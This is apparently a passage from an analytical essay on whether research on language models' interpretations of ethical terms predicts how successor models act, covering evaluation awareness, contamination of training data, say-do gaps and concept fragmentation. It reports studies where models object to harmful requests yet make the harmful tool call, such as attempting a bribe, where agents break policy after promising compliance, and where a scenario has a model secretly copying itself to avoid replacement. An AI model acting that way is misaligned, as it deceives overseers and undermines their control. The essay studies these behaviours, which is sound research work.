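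A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines a prediction only if the model would answer differently without it. A model that suspects a test everywhere, including on a real hospital ward, might behave the same there as in an experiment. A model also has an obvious reason to hide cheating, but less reason to hide that it thinks a guide dog is allowed in a restaurant. Value terms are probably a harder case. A model that believes someone is checking its safety may choose the most cautious interpretation of "helping to cause a death" and refuse the operation, then interpret the phrase differently when a surgeon is waiting and nobody seems to be watching.

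### When the study becomes training data

A successor could be trained on today's studies. Snoswell and colleagues found that the number of papers evaluating models' ethics was doubling about every 14 months. Researchers also tend to publish their materials, as good scientific practice requires. Bose released the prompts and 41,904 recorded trials, and Kilov and colleagues put the models' answers to their new cases online. Those cases were new to the six models in the study, but a later model may have been trained on both the cases and those models' answers.

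Successors can also learn from the discussion around the studies. People write about how an AI ought to resolve hard cases, which verdicts embarrassed a developer and which critics praised. When a successor is asked whether a patient with a beating heart is dead, its training data may already include a dozen papers on how AIs answer that question. If it gives the answer in the papers, a researcher can't easily tell whether an old tendency has persisted or the successor has recognised the question.

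A successor may learn its interpretations from published studies of earlier models. Humans learn what "consent" covers partly by reading how other people have settled hard cases, and we accept that as a legitimate way to learn. If a successor learns from these studies that AIs treat a certain patient as dead, and then treats such patients as dead in real use, the researchers who predicted this were right, even though publishing the studies helped bring it about. Contamination of this kind would then be one way interpretations pass from one system to the next.

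There is some experimental evidence that training a model on descriptions of how AIs behave can influence its own behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Extra synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened but persisted after the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant.

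That finding falls far short of showing that a forecast about "death" would fulfil itself. Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the amount of such text, whereas a few papers on brain death would be a tiny part of a successor's training data. They also measured good and bad behaviour in general, and a model could pick up a general picture of AIs as helpful and honest without picking up anyone's view of the brainstem. A successor might also learn only how to answer the published vignettes, just as the larger Llama model seems to have learned something about Asch's lines that barely carried over to symbols. The forecast would then appear correct in every later test but fail when the model was used in a hospital.

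A successor's answers could also depend on what the papers say about earlier models' answers. A paper might report that most models permit the operation, then argue that they are wrong. A successor that learned the models' answer would confirm the forecast, but one that learned the criticism would refute it. Every resolution has defenders in the literature on death, so it isn't obvious which one a successor would adopt.

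Researchers could measure part of this effect by withholding some of their work. Suppose they write 400 new vignettes, record the verdict that most current models give on each, publish a random half with the verdicts, and keep the other half offline. Years later, a successor gives the predicted verdict on 80% of the published vignettes and 65% of the withheld ones. The gap of 15 points, give or take about 4, estimates how much publication raised the forecast's accuracy. The researchers could then present both halves to the successor again as realistic work tasks. If the gap remained, the successor would have learned an interpretation from the published cases, whereas if the gap vanished, it would have learned only the answers to a test.

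The 65% would still not measure persistence alone, because a successor could apply what it learned from the published half to the withheld half. The researchers would also have to keep the withheld vignettes away from any service that trains on its users' prompts, which is difficult because recording a model's verdict requires showing it the vignette.

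## Do models act on the meanings they state?

A model's verdict can be a poor guide to its actions even if the verdict stays the same when the question is reworded and doesn't derive from a known experiment. A say-do gap is a difference between what a model says it would do, or says a term requires, and what it does. For example, a model might answer, however the question is worded, that a surgeon may not take the heart of a patient whose brain still regulates one hormone. The same model, working as an agent with a transplant list and a scheduling tool, might book the operation anyway.

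### What a questionnaire takes for granted

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine studies that describe a situation to a model in a few lines and ask it what is right or what it would do. Drawing conclusions about conduct from the answers requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the answers carry over to the same model once a scaffold connects it to tools. The second, situation-generalization, is that behaviour carries over from the situations studied to the many others a system will meet. Evaluation awareness threatens the second assumption, but they concentrate on the first, which they think researchers have neglected.

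They name four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and an agent built on that model. The most vivid is in the inputs. In their sample questionnaire item, a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It must then say whether it will. They also write out the inputs an agent in that position might receive, none of which mentions copying: a chat about lunch, a cheerful email about a model update, a fire safety policy, some gossip about a rival's benchmark scores and a folder of deployment instructions.

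The outputs differ too. A model answering a questionnaire usually picks from a short list, while an agent builds its actions from searches, commands and messages that may each look harmless. The third difference is interaction, since an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts over many steps. The last is internal processing. Scaffolds add memory and planning prompts, so the model may handle the same question differently.

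Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence for each difference, but some of it is more relevant than the rest. For inputs, they cite prompt sensitivity and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. For interaction, they cite findings that models make more mistakes when their earlier replies contain mistakes. For outputs and internal processing, they rely largely on gains in ability. In one case, a simple scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds matter, but a model can get better at arithmetic without changing how it interprets "consent".

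The most relevant evidence comes from studies that compare how the same model behaves in chat and as an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training and found that it then behaved well in chat but not in agentic tasks.

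Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and scaffold-generalization an open empirical question. But they ask whether questionnaires can measure a system's safety across all its uses, which is very broad. Predicting how a model will apply one term in one kind of work requires a much narrower generalization.

A model's answer could predict its conduct if the model can foresee what it would do and reports this honestly. Models seem to be weak at this. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and scored them on 23 habits, such as whether an agent asks the user questions before answering. When the models reported how they typically behave, they named their own most common behaviour for only about half of the habits. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2026) extracted six traits from 27,803 records of agents at work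 and compared them with the models' scores on a personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, about what unrelated scores would produce by chance with several dozen models. This comparison is a harsh test, because psychologists wrote the questionnaire for humans and a programming agent may have nothing that corresponds to extraversion.

Both groups also found that the agents behaved fairly consistently across sets of tasks. An agent's past behaviour therefore seems to predict its future behaviour better than its self-description does. The same is often true of people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets in which participants' answers to hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas did not predict what they did when they faced a real one.

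### Judging, choosing and advising

The trolley problem has also been used to compare models' judgments with their choices. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen models whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible, whether they would divert it, and whether they would make the same choice in an equivalent story about an aircraft. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of diverting for seven of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

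| Model | Diverting is permissible | Would divert the trolley | Would divert the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 100 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 100 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8 | 30.4 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.3 | 1.2 | 61.2 |

Schelb and colleagues count only the first two models as consistent across all three versions. Some of the apparent inconsistency is not a contradiction, because a person can think an act is permissible and still decline to do it. It is more troubling that Qwen 2.5 7B usually called diverting the trolley impermissible but always chose to divert it.

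Even that may be a smaller gap between what models say and what they do than it looks. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the same answer to the first two questions, then changed it in more than half of its replies when the story involved an aircraft instead of a trolley. Changing the question from "is it permissible" to "would you" might shift answers for equally superficial reasons. The models also "chose" only by answering another multiple-choice question, so the experiment compares two things they say rather than what they say with what they do.

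Giving advice is closer to acting. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, wrote 4,941 dilemmas in which someone asks for guidance. Models first stated which of ten values, such as security or tradition, they would encourage in their advice, and then wrote it. On a scale where 1 means the advice perfectly matches the stated values and random labels score about 0.30, the four models scored between 0.40 and 0.50. Reasoning step by step before writing lowered the match by about 0.04 in three models and raised it by 0.02 in the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash.

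The low scores probably exaggerate the gap. If a reply doesn't mention a value, the scoring treats it as neutral toward that value. A model that favours security in principle is therefore marked as a mismatch whenever it gives sensible advice without mentioning security. This scoring rule is less likely to explain the effect of reasoning, because it applied to replies both with and without reasoning. That effect is small, but it is evidence against expecting a successor to act on its stated values simply because it thinks for longer.

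### Refusing in words while acting with tools

The comparison is clearer when models have tools, because a tool call either happens or doesn't. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models ordinary-sounding workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men and leaving the reason out of the records. Each model faced 108 scenarios in five languages, under two system prompts, and in six versions (one plain and five that each added a kind of social pressure), for a total of 194,400 trials across all models. Each model had 21 tools that were harmless in themselves. Another model then read the final reply and the tool calls together and classified the result.

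In 16,822 trials, the model made a substantive call, meaning one that could change something and had some content. In 8.57% of those, the model made a harmful call while also refusing or objecting on ethical grounds. In one case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

The 8.57% is a share of only the trials in which a model made a tool call, and the models made none in more than 90% of trials. It amounts to about 1,440 trials, or 0.7% of the total. The share was 50.37% for Llama 4 Scout, 37.55% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.03% for GPT-4.1. The two Llama models together produced about half of all the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never made a substantive call, so they took no harmful action that a refusal could contradict.

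The rate is also uncertain. In a sample of 83 Portuguese cases, a human annotator agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's say-do labels. Correcting for the judge's errors in that sample gives an estimate of 12.89%, with an interval from about 5% to 24%. But models do sometimes object to a call in words and make it anyway. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed the company's records. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same combination of verbal refusal and forbidden call in all six of the leading models it tested. In 219 of these cases, the system prompt had instructed the model to check for authorisation first.

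These models understood the request, because they stated what was wrong with it. So at least some models can interpret a term correctly without acting on that interpretation. Across all the trials, models took harmful action 2.76% of the time when the system prompt asked them to weigh requests carefully and refuse unethical ones, and 13.64% when it didn't.

A gap can also appear because the question was too general. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's role description, memories and rules. In each of 5,760 runs, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a multiple-choice compliance case, and then pushed back on its answer. A judge rated the stated commitment to policy as strong or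 absolute in every run, but agents with the standard role description and memories still ended up breaking policy in 2.9% of runs on Gemma 4, 5.5% on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 6.2% on GLM 5.3 Flash.

Every run began with a strong commitment, so the gap is the rate of non-compliance, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the agents that broke the policy may have misread it rather than abandoned a promise. Either way, a company that replaced Gemma with GLM and asked the new agent whether it would follow the rules would get the same assurance as before and about twice as many violations.

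### Where the gap opens

Some reported gaps between what models say and what they do come mostly from the way researchers extract the model's decision from its reply. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker against copies of themselves and explain each move before making it. When software inferred the stated decision from phrases in the explanation, such as "best to call", the result differed from the actual move 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The explanations often mentioned several possible moves, and the software had picked the wrong one. The models had also written their decision on a separate labelled line, and when Wang used that line instead, the disagreement fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

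Wang found a larger gap earlier in the process. In another experiment, Haiku had to estimate its chance of winning, work out the price of staying in as a share of the pot, restate a rule for comparing the two, and announce a decision. In one hand it put its chance at 42% and the price at 16.7%. Under the rule it had just restated, it should have raised, because its chance exceeded the price by more than 5 points. It called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength". Of 218 such errors, all but one were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

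So a model may state a sound definition of "consent", reach a verdict that doesn't follow from it, and then act on the verdict. A researcher who had asked only for the definition would predict the wrong action. Asking for the verdict might work better, but Wang's models announced each decision immediately before acting on it, and a verdict on a vignette in a separate conversation may predict the action less well.

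Neither of these comparisons shows what the model had represented about its situation when it acted. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure that in a small maze, where gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained simple classifiers to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key, from the model's internal activity. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each state of the maze. They could then calculate how much value a move *a* gave up, compared with the best move available:

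*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)],

where *g* is the inferred value of the state a move leads to, and E averages over the states the agent might be in, according to the classifiers. If *R* is zero, the move was the best one given what the agent represented and valued.

Over 3,194 decisions, *R* averaged 0.467 when the researchers made the model move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The classifiers located the agent less precisely after the model had reasoned, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a more precise representation of the maze. In three cases, the model was asked separately about a direction and correctly reported that it was blocked, but moved in that direction anyway.

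Those three cases are the closest in structure to a vignette study, but Okcu and colleagues offer them only as illustrations. The averages depend on a rough estimate of what the model valued. That estimate predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions, so some of the measured gap could be error in the estimate.

The evidence suggests that capable models nearly always carry out a decision they have just clearly stated, and that large gaps between such decisions and actions are mostly artefacts. There is better evidence that models reach verdicts that don't match the rules they state and describe their own habits inaccurately, and that some models refuse a request in text but still make the tool call. Predicting an agent's conduct from a vignette study involves at least one further difficulty, because a vignette describes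 the case for the model, whereas an agent must make sense of its situation by itself.

### What acting adds to classifying

A vignette identifies the term at issue, but a model working as an agent has to notice it without help, often from a detail that nobody thought important. Suppose a model rejects 95% of doubtful cases when asked about them, but as an agent it notices the doubt in only 60% and treats the rest as routine. It will then reject only 57% of doubtful cases (95% of 60%), even though it interprets the term the same way in both settings. Noticing is probably hardest when a concept has just fragmented, because the agent's forms, databases and instructions all date from when the term seemed to have one meaning.

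An agent must also apply its reading repeatedly. If it follows its stated reading in 95% of decisions and its lapses are independent, it will complete a twenty-decision task without a lapse only 36% of the time, though real lapses are unlikely to be independent. An agent that writes its reading down and consults the note may be more consistent, but it will also repeat any error in the note. Text in an agent's working memory can strongly influence its decisions. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct, the model's preferred move usually changed. Even when the model had already given its first choice at least 95% probability, its preference changed in 62.5% of cases.

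Some variation between steps may be deliberate. An agent could have drawn the line between life and death differently for each purpose, as Halevy and Brody recommended. To distinguish this from drift, a researcher would have to check whether the agent always gives the same verdict for the same purpose.

The largest difference may come from search. A researcher chooses the cases in a vignette study, whereas an agent chooses among plans, and it prefers the ones that best achieve its goal. Suppose an agent's reading of a rule wrongly permits 1% of possible plans, and those plans are cheaper because they skip whatever makes the rule costly to follow. On randomly chosen cases the reading looks 99% accurate. But if the agent compares 200 plans and takes the cheapest one its reading permits, the chance that at least one bad plan is among them is

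1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

and it will choose a bad plan 87% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that bad plans are always cheaper, which is too pessimistic for most tasks. Still, the direction of the effect is general. The harder an agent searches, the more often it will act on the unusual cases where its reading is least reliable, and a more capable successor can presumably search harder.

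### An agent told to obtain consent

Suppose a clinic tells its agent to obtain each patient's consent before sending scans to a research group. One patient, Rosa, has an AI delegate that handles her correspondence, and it replies that she is happy to take part.

When a patient signs a form herself, she usually knows about the request and has made a decision, and the clinic has a record of it. When a delegate signs for her, the clinic can have a signed form even though she doesn't know about the request and hasn't made a decision. Rosa may have told her delegate months ago to deal with her medical paperwork and may never have heard of the study. The law already lets people act through others, for example under a power of attorney, but the person who holds that power can normally be questioned and held responsible. The instruction can be read in at least four ways.

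| "Consent" requires that | Does the delegate's yes count? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa understands and agrees | no | contact Rosa herself |
| someone Rosa authorised agrees | yes, if her instructions cover research | ask for the instructions and check them |
| Rosa would agree if asked | yes, if the delegate predicts her well | look for evidence of her views |
| there is a yes on record | yes | file the reply |

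A model asked in a vignette whether Rosa has consented might well choose the second reading and answer that it depends on what she authorised. That answer is sensible, but it leaves much uncertain about what the model would do as the clinic's agent.

The reply may come from Rosa's own address, in the first person, with "sent by my assistant" in small print at the bottom. The clinic's database has a single box for "consent received", and an agent that ticks it has adopted the last reading in the table without considering the others. Whether anyone finds out depends partly on whether the agent states its assumptions. Song and colleagues found that most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller ones, tended to do so, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. Instead of only ticking the box, an agent might add a note that it is assuming the delegate had authority, which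 an auditor could question.

Suppose the agent does notice, asks for Rosa's instructions, and decides they are enough because they cover "routine medical paperwork". Two weeks later the research group asks for genetic data as well, and the delegate agrees within a second. A month after that, the delegate withdraws Rosa from the study. An agent that cares about authorisation should check again before sharing genetic data, because that isn't routine paperwork. It could reasonably check less before accepting the withdrawal, because wrongly leaving Rosa out does less harm than wrongly including her. But an agent that relies on an earlier note reading "delegate's consent valid" may treat all three messages alike.

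Suppose the agent has 400 patients to ask and a Friday deadline. Patients take days to answer, and many never do, while delegates answer at once and nearly always agree. An agent looking for the fastest route will write to the delegates first, learn which phrasing they accept, and perhaps offer a free delegate to every patient who lacks one. If 20 patients already had delegates and 200 more accept the offer, over half of the patients will answer through a delegate, which was a rare exception when the clinic wrote its instruction. Each yes may satisfy the authorisation reading, but few of the patients will have thought about the study.

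A researcher could find out why a model fails to act on its stated interpretation by presenting the same facts as a vignette, as a simulated clinic task, and as the same task with a warning that some replies may come from AI delegates. Suppose the model rejects consent from an unauthorised delegate in 90% of the vignettes, 50% of the plain tasks and 85% of the tasks with the warning. Then failure to notice the problem accounts for 35 of the 40 percentage points lost between vignette and task, and a better definition of "consent" would do little to recover them. The researcher could also tighten the deadline and count how many requests the model sends to delegates, to see whether it seeks out doubtful cases.

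## Does handling a borderline case predict handling a fragmented concept?

The clinic's agent has to decide whether a delegate's yes counts as Rosa's consent. This may be a hard case for a concept that otherwise works, or a sign that the concept of consent has fragmented. Studies of how language models apply rules help predict how a successor will interpret concepts only if models handle fragmented concepts much as they handle concepts that still work.

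### Three kinds of trouble with an old term

*Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) examines the view that a term refers to whatever fits a set of assumptions about it. For "atom", the set might be that atoms are the smallest parts of matter chemists can separate, that each element has its own species of atom, and that atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios. Nobody has settled exactly which assumptions belong in such a set. Papineau argues that this imprecision is usually harmless because it rarely leaves open what the term refers to. This idea helps to separate three situations that a successor model could meet.

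A new case can be hard to decide without changing the world model. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs may have to decide whether the ban covers a customer's tame wolf. Any reasonable selection of beliefs about dogs still picks out the same kind of animal.

A concept fragments when a new distinction divides an old category, so that different selections of the beliefs associated with the concept pick out different things. This happened to the concept of death when ventilators made it possible to keep a person's heart beating after their brain had permanently stopped working. Papineau proposes tightening the definition, which requires someone to choose which beliefs it should include.

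Sometimes nothing matches the old category. Suppose a law spares anyone who committed a crime while possessed by a spirit, and the courts stop believing in spirits. They could apply the law to nobody, or to people with the psychological disturbances that earlier courts had taken for possession. Papineau thinks "spirit possession" refers to nothing, but a judge could agree with him and still not know what to do with the law.

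Nearly all the restaurant rules, insurance claims and forum posts in the studies described so far present new cases within an unchanged world model. No published experiment seems to have given a language model a value term that had just fragmented and recorded which meaning the model kept. Asking today's models about brain death wouldn't test this, because their training data include decades of argument about it. So the evidence on whether handling borderline cases predicts handling fragmented concepts consists of philosophical arguments, a toy model and some history.

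Some writers expect AI systems to cause such splits themselves. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines a system trained to be transparent when transparency means explaining one's reasoning clearly. The system then learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean either clear or faithful explanation, and the original training didn't distinguish them. Likewise, an assistant may win so much trust that users approve things they would otherwise refuse, which separates explicit approval from unmanipulated choice. Spizzirri argues that retraining on new human preferences won't repair this, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

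That last step is too strong, since people can coin new terms, and Spizzirri has just done so. The distinctions are also older than Spizzirri implies. English courts have long set aside gifts and contracts obtained by abusing a relationship of trust, so a model trained on legal texts could treat manipulated approval as a familiar hard case. Whether a concept has fragmented therefore depends partly on which distinctions a system already has.

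### What could a survey of Newtonians have predicted?

Physics has a cleaner example. Newtonian physicists believed that an object's mass stays the same however fast it moves, and that mass multiplied by velocity gives momentum. In relativity, no single quantity does both. An object's proper mass *m*, also called its rest mass, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass *M* grows with its speed *v*:

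*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Multiplying velocity by *M*, not by *m*, gives the momentum. The philosopher Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field's view, the Newtonians' word "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both.

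Earlier usage gives no basis for choosing between the two because they were practically equal in the cases Newtonians studied. For a one-kilogram object moving as fast as the Earth moves around the Sun, they differ by about five micrograms. At 60% of the speed of light, they differ by a quarter of a kilogram, and another Newtonian belief, that mass is force divided by acceleration, gives a third value.

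| Newtonian belief about mass | What a 1 kg object's "mass" must be at 60% of light speed |
|---|---|
| It does not depend on speed | 1 kg |
| Multiplied by velocity, it gives momentum | 1.25 kg |
| It is the force divided by the acceleration, for a sideways push | 1.25 kg |
| It is the force divided by the acceleration, for a push along the direction of motion | 1.95 kg |

Relativistic mass therefore preserves less of Newton's theory than it seems to. The physicist Strassler makes this point against people who present relativity as Newton's theory with a mass that grows with speed.

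Suppose someone had asked a thousand physicists in 1850 about hard cases, such as whether a stone loses mass when carried up a mountain, where it weighs slightly less, or whether a sealed jar loses mass when a candle burns inside it. Their answers would have predicted fairly well what later physicists said about stones and jars. But they would have revealed almost nothing about which of two quantities would later be called "mass", because both fit the answers equally well. A bigger survey would not have helped. If two meanings agree on 998 of 1,000 cases, only the answers to the other two cases help predict which meaning will be chosen.

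The surveyor could instead have asked which quantity people would call mass if no single quantity both stayed constant and gave momentum when multiplied by velocity. The replies might have been useful, but to think of that question in 1850, the surveyor would have had to suspect that these two beliefs in particular would conflict. *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential* (Thorsteinsson, 2017) discusses a similar difficulty for philosophers who try to say what past scientists were referring to. The philosophers use hindsight to select the beliefs that fix a term's reference, a selection the scientists themselves did not make.

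Even a good answer to the conditional question might not have predicted the outcome, because usage kept changing after physicists understood the split. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reports that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years, and that "mass" increasingly meant proper mass. Brown attributes the change to arguments in journals and to standard practice in particle physics. The arguments were about which definition was more logical and which would confuse beginners less. A Newtonian had no opinion on either point, because both concern how well a word works within a theory that did not exist yet.

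Some philosophers deny that "mass" split. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that a term keeps its referent through a change of theory if there are few similar things it could refer to instead. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Norton holds that Newton's and Einstein's theories likewise refer to the same property, because at ordinary speeds they assign the Moon the same mass, apart from tiny errors. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, also denies that the word's reference changed.

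This seems a fair reply to the sweeping claim that every new theory gives every term a new meaning, but it helps less with prediction. Norton compares the theories at low speeds, where both apply and where proper and relativistic mass agree with Newton about equally well. A forecaster needs to know what happens at high speeds, where Norton's loose description of mass as resistance to acceleration gives different values depending on the direction of the push.

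Norton's distinction is still useful because it suggests that prediction should be easier for terms with few possible successor concepts, and value terms probably have many. Norton contrasts naming a walled city, which is hard to mistake, with dividing open land into states, where a small shift in a line on the map may or may not move the border. "Consent" looks more like the open land, as do some scientific terms. *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds* argues that the idea of partial reference fits classical genetics badly, because biological kinds lack the hidden essences that philosophers have traditionally ascribed to natural kinds. If biology is the better comparison for value terms, the example of "mass" makes fragmentation look tidier than it will be, since physicists had only a few sharply defined quantities to choose from.

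### Translating a goal from one corridor to another

A designer might try to avoid the choice by giving the successor a mechanical procedure for carrying its goals from an old world model to a new one. De Blanc worked one out for very small models. Each model has a finite set of states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has a utility (a number for how good a state is) for every state of the old model but for no state of the new one.

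The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a mixture of old states. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states in its mixture. To find φ, the procedure also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. Writing 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, it makes this total as small as it can:

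Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For example, the first term compares the new model's prediction for each action with the prediction the agent gets by translating into the old model, making the prediction there and translating back.

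De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The procedure matches each new end with the corresponding old end, the second new cell with the second old one, and the fourth new cell with the third old one. It matches the new middle cell with a roughly equal mixture of the second and third old cells. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

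The result is less comforting if the agent wanted to stand in the third cell. That cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end of the old corridor, but in the new corridor those descriptions fit different cells.

| New cell | Made up of | Utility from the procedure | If the goal was "one step from the right end" | If the goal was "two steps from the left end" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
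| 1 | old cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | half old cell 2, half old cell 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | old cell 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure favours the fourth cell because it requires the two models to predict each other well. That requirement concerns accuracy, not what the agent or its designer wanted. Nothing in the old utilities favours the fourth cell, since they assigned a 1 to a cell and contained neither description.

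The total also counts errors about movement and errors about observation equally, and a different weighting could produce a different map. De Blanc's search got stuck at several different solutions, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. Two agents with the same old values could therefore end up with different new ones if their searches stopped at different solutions.

Averaging is also a choice. Suppose the agent is in the new middle cell, and moving one step right carries a penalty of 0.6. The procedure gives the step a value of about 0.5, so the agent stays. An agent that gave no credit for a half match would value the step at 1 and move. No old cell was half the target, so the old utilities don't determine which valuation is right, and asking the agent about every position in the old corridor wouldn't have revealed whether it would take the step.

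### Reasons to expect a break

Writers on AI alignment call a broader version of this difficulty the ontology identification problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* presents it through an imaginary machine meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since each carbon atom in diamond is bonded to four others. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and give the machine a world model that treats carbon atoms as basic objects. What does the machine do when experiments reveal protons and neutrons?

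A sensible machine would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. But if a machine could only consider universes made of basic atoms, the simplest explanation open to it would be that a vast computer, itself made of basic atoms, was simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamond outside the simulation, with unpredictable effects on everything inside. Nothing it did before the discovery would have revealed the problem.

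One reader objects in a comment on the article that this is an artefact of the toy example. The reader argues that nobody would build a capable system by writing "carbon" into a fixed model of the world, and that whatever process first taught a system what a word refers to could teach it again under the new physics. The objection seems right for language models, which learn words from use. A successor is unlikely to lose track of people merely because its model of physics has changed.

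The objection doesn't address borderline cases. Once the machine knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. It could find and perfectly describe every such atom without knowing whether to count it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition includes or excludes chimpanzees, so it decides a moral question even if its author thought of it as technical. The machine could ask its programmers, but only if its concept of "programmer" still works after it learns the new physics.

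Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, gives a reason to expect trouble with value terms in particular. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well when they are used only to predict the natural world, so it may well have a recognisable concept of an electron. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, humans have a concept of things being "easy to understand" because understanding takes them effort. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no matching concept, or several that draw different distinctions. Yudkowsky thinks human values depend heavily on such facts about humans.

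If this is right, vignettes about dogs and vehicles test models where their concepts are most likely to resemble ours, so success there is weak evidence about "harm" or "dignity". *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a different but compatible argument, that a very advanced system would probably still sort dogs from other animals by much the same features as people do, because there may be no better way to do it. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, since people themselves keep replacing them with more useful ones. Concepts that people invent for a special purpose are also more likely to become alien. An example is the concept of a pawn in chess, which nobody would form without the game. "Consent" is somewhat like "pawn", because people developed it largely to decide who may do what to whom.

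### Reasons to expect continuity

The natural abstraction hypothesis, the basis of John Wentworth's research programme, supports the opposite view. It holds that the structure of the world leads almost any capable learner to the same basic concepts. If so, a successor would keep most of our categories because they already fit that structure.

This hypothesis suggests that a successor will find the same replacements for an old concept as we would. For example, any capable physicist, human or not, would presumably discover both rest mass and the total energy that relativistic mass measures. But even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't predict which replacement the successor will take an old rule to be about.

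Language models learn from human text rather than raw observation, and Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that this already gives them a grasp of concepts such as morality. In their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, and a model acquires those connections in training. Their argument rests on a theory of meaning, not on experiments. It answers part of Yudkowsky's worry, since a system that has to predict what people write needs some representation of effort, pain and embarrassment, even if it experiences none of them. But a system can use a concept to predict people without using it to guide its own decisions. Pock and colleagues also describe society's concepts as full of internal conflict, and language models as small copies of society. On this account, a model that has learned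 "fairness" has also learned the disagreements over it, and may be able to argue for any side.

The better case for continuity is that today's models and their successors will share many precedents. Today's training data already describe what people did when "species", "acid" and "death" fragmented, and they contain most of the examples a successor will have when it meets a newly fragmented concept. Perhaps a model that favours separate terms for separate purposes in the old examples would do the same with a new one. A habit of resolving such problems would then carry over, and researchers could look for that habit now by inventing terms that fragment inside a fictional world.

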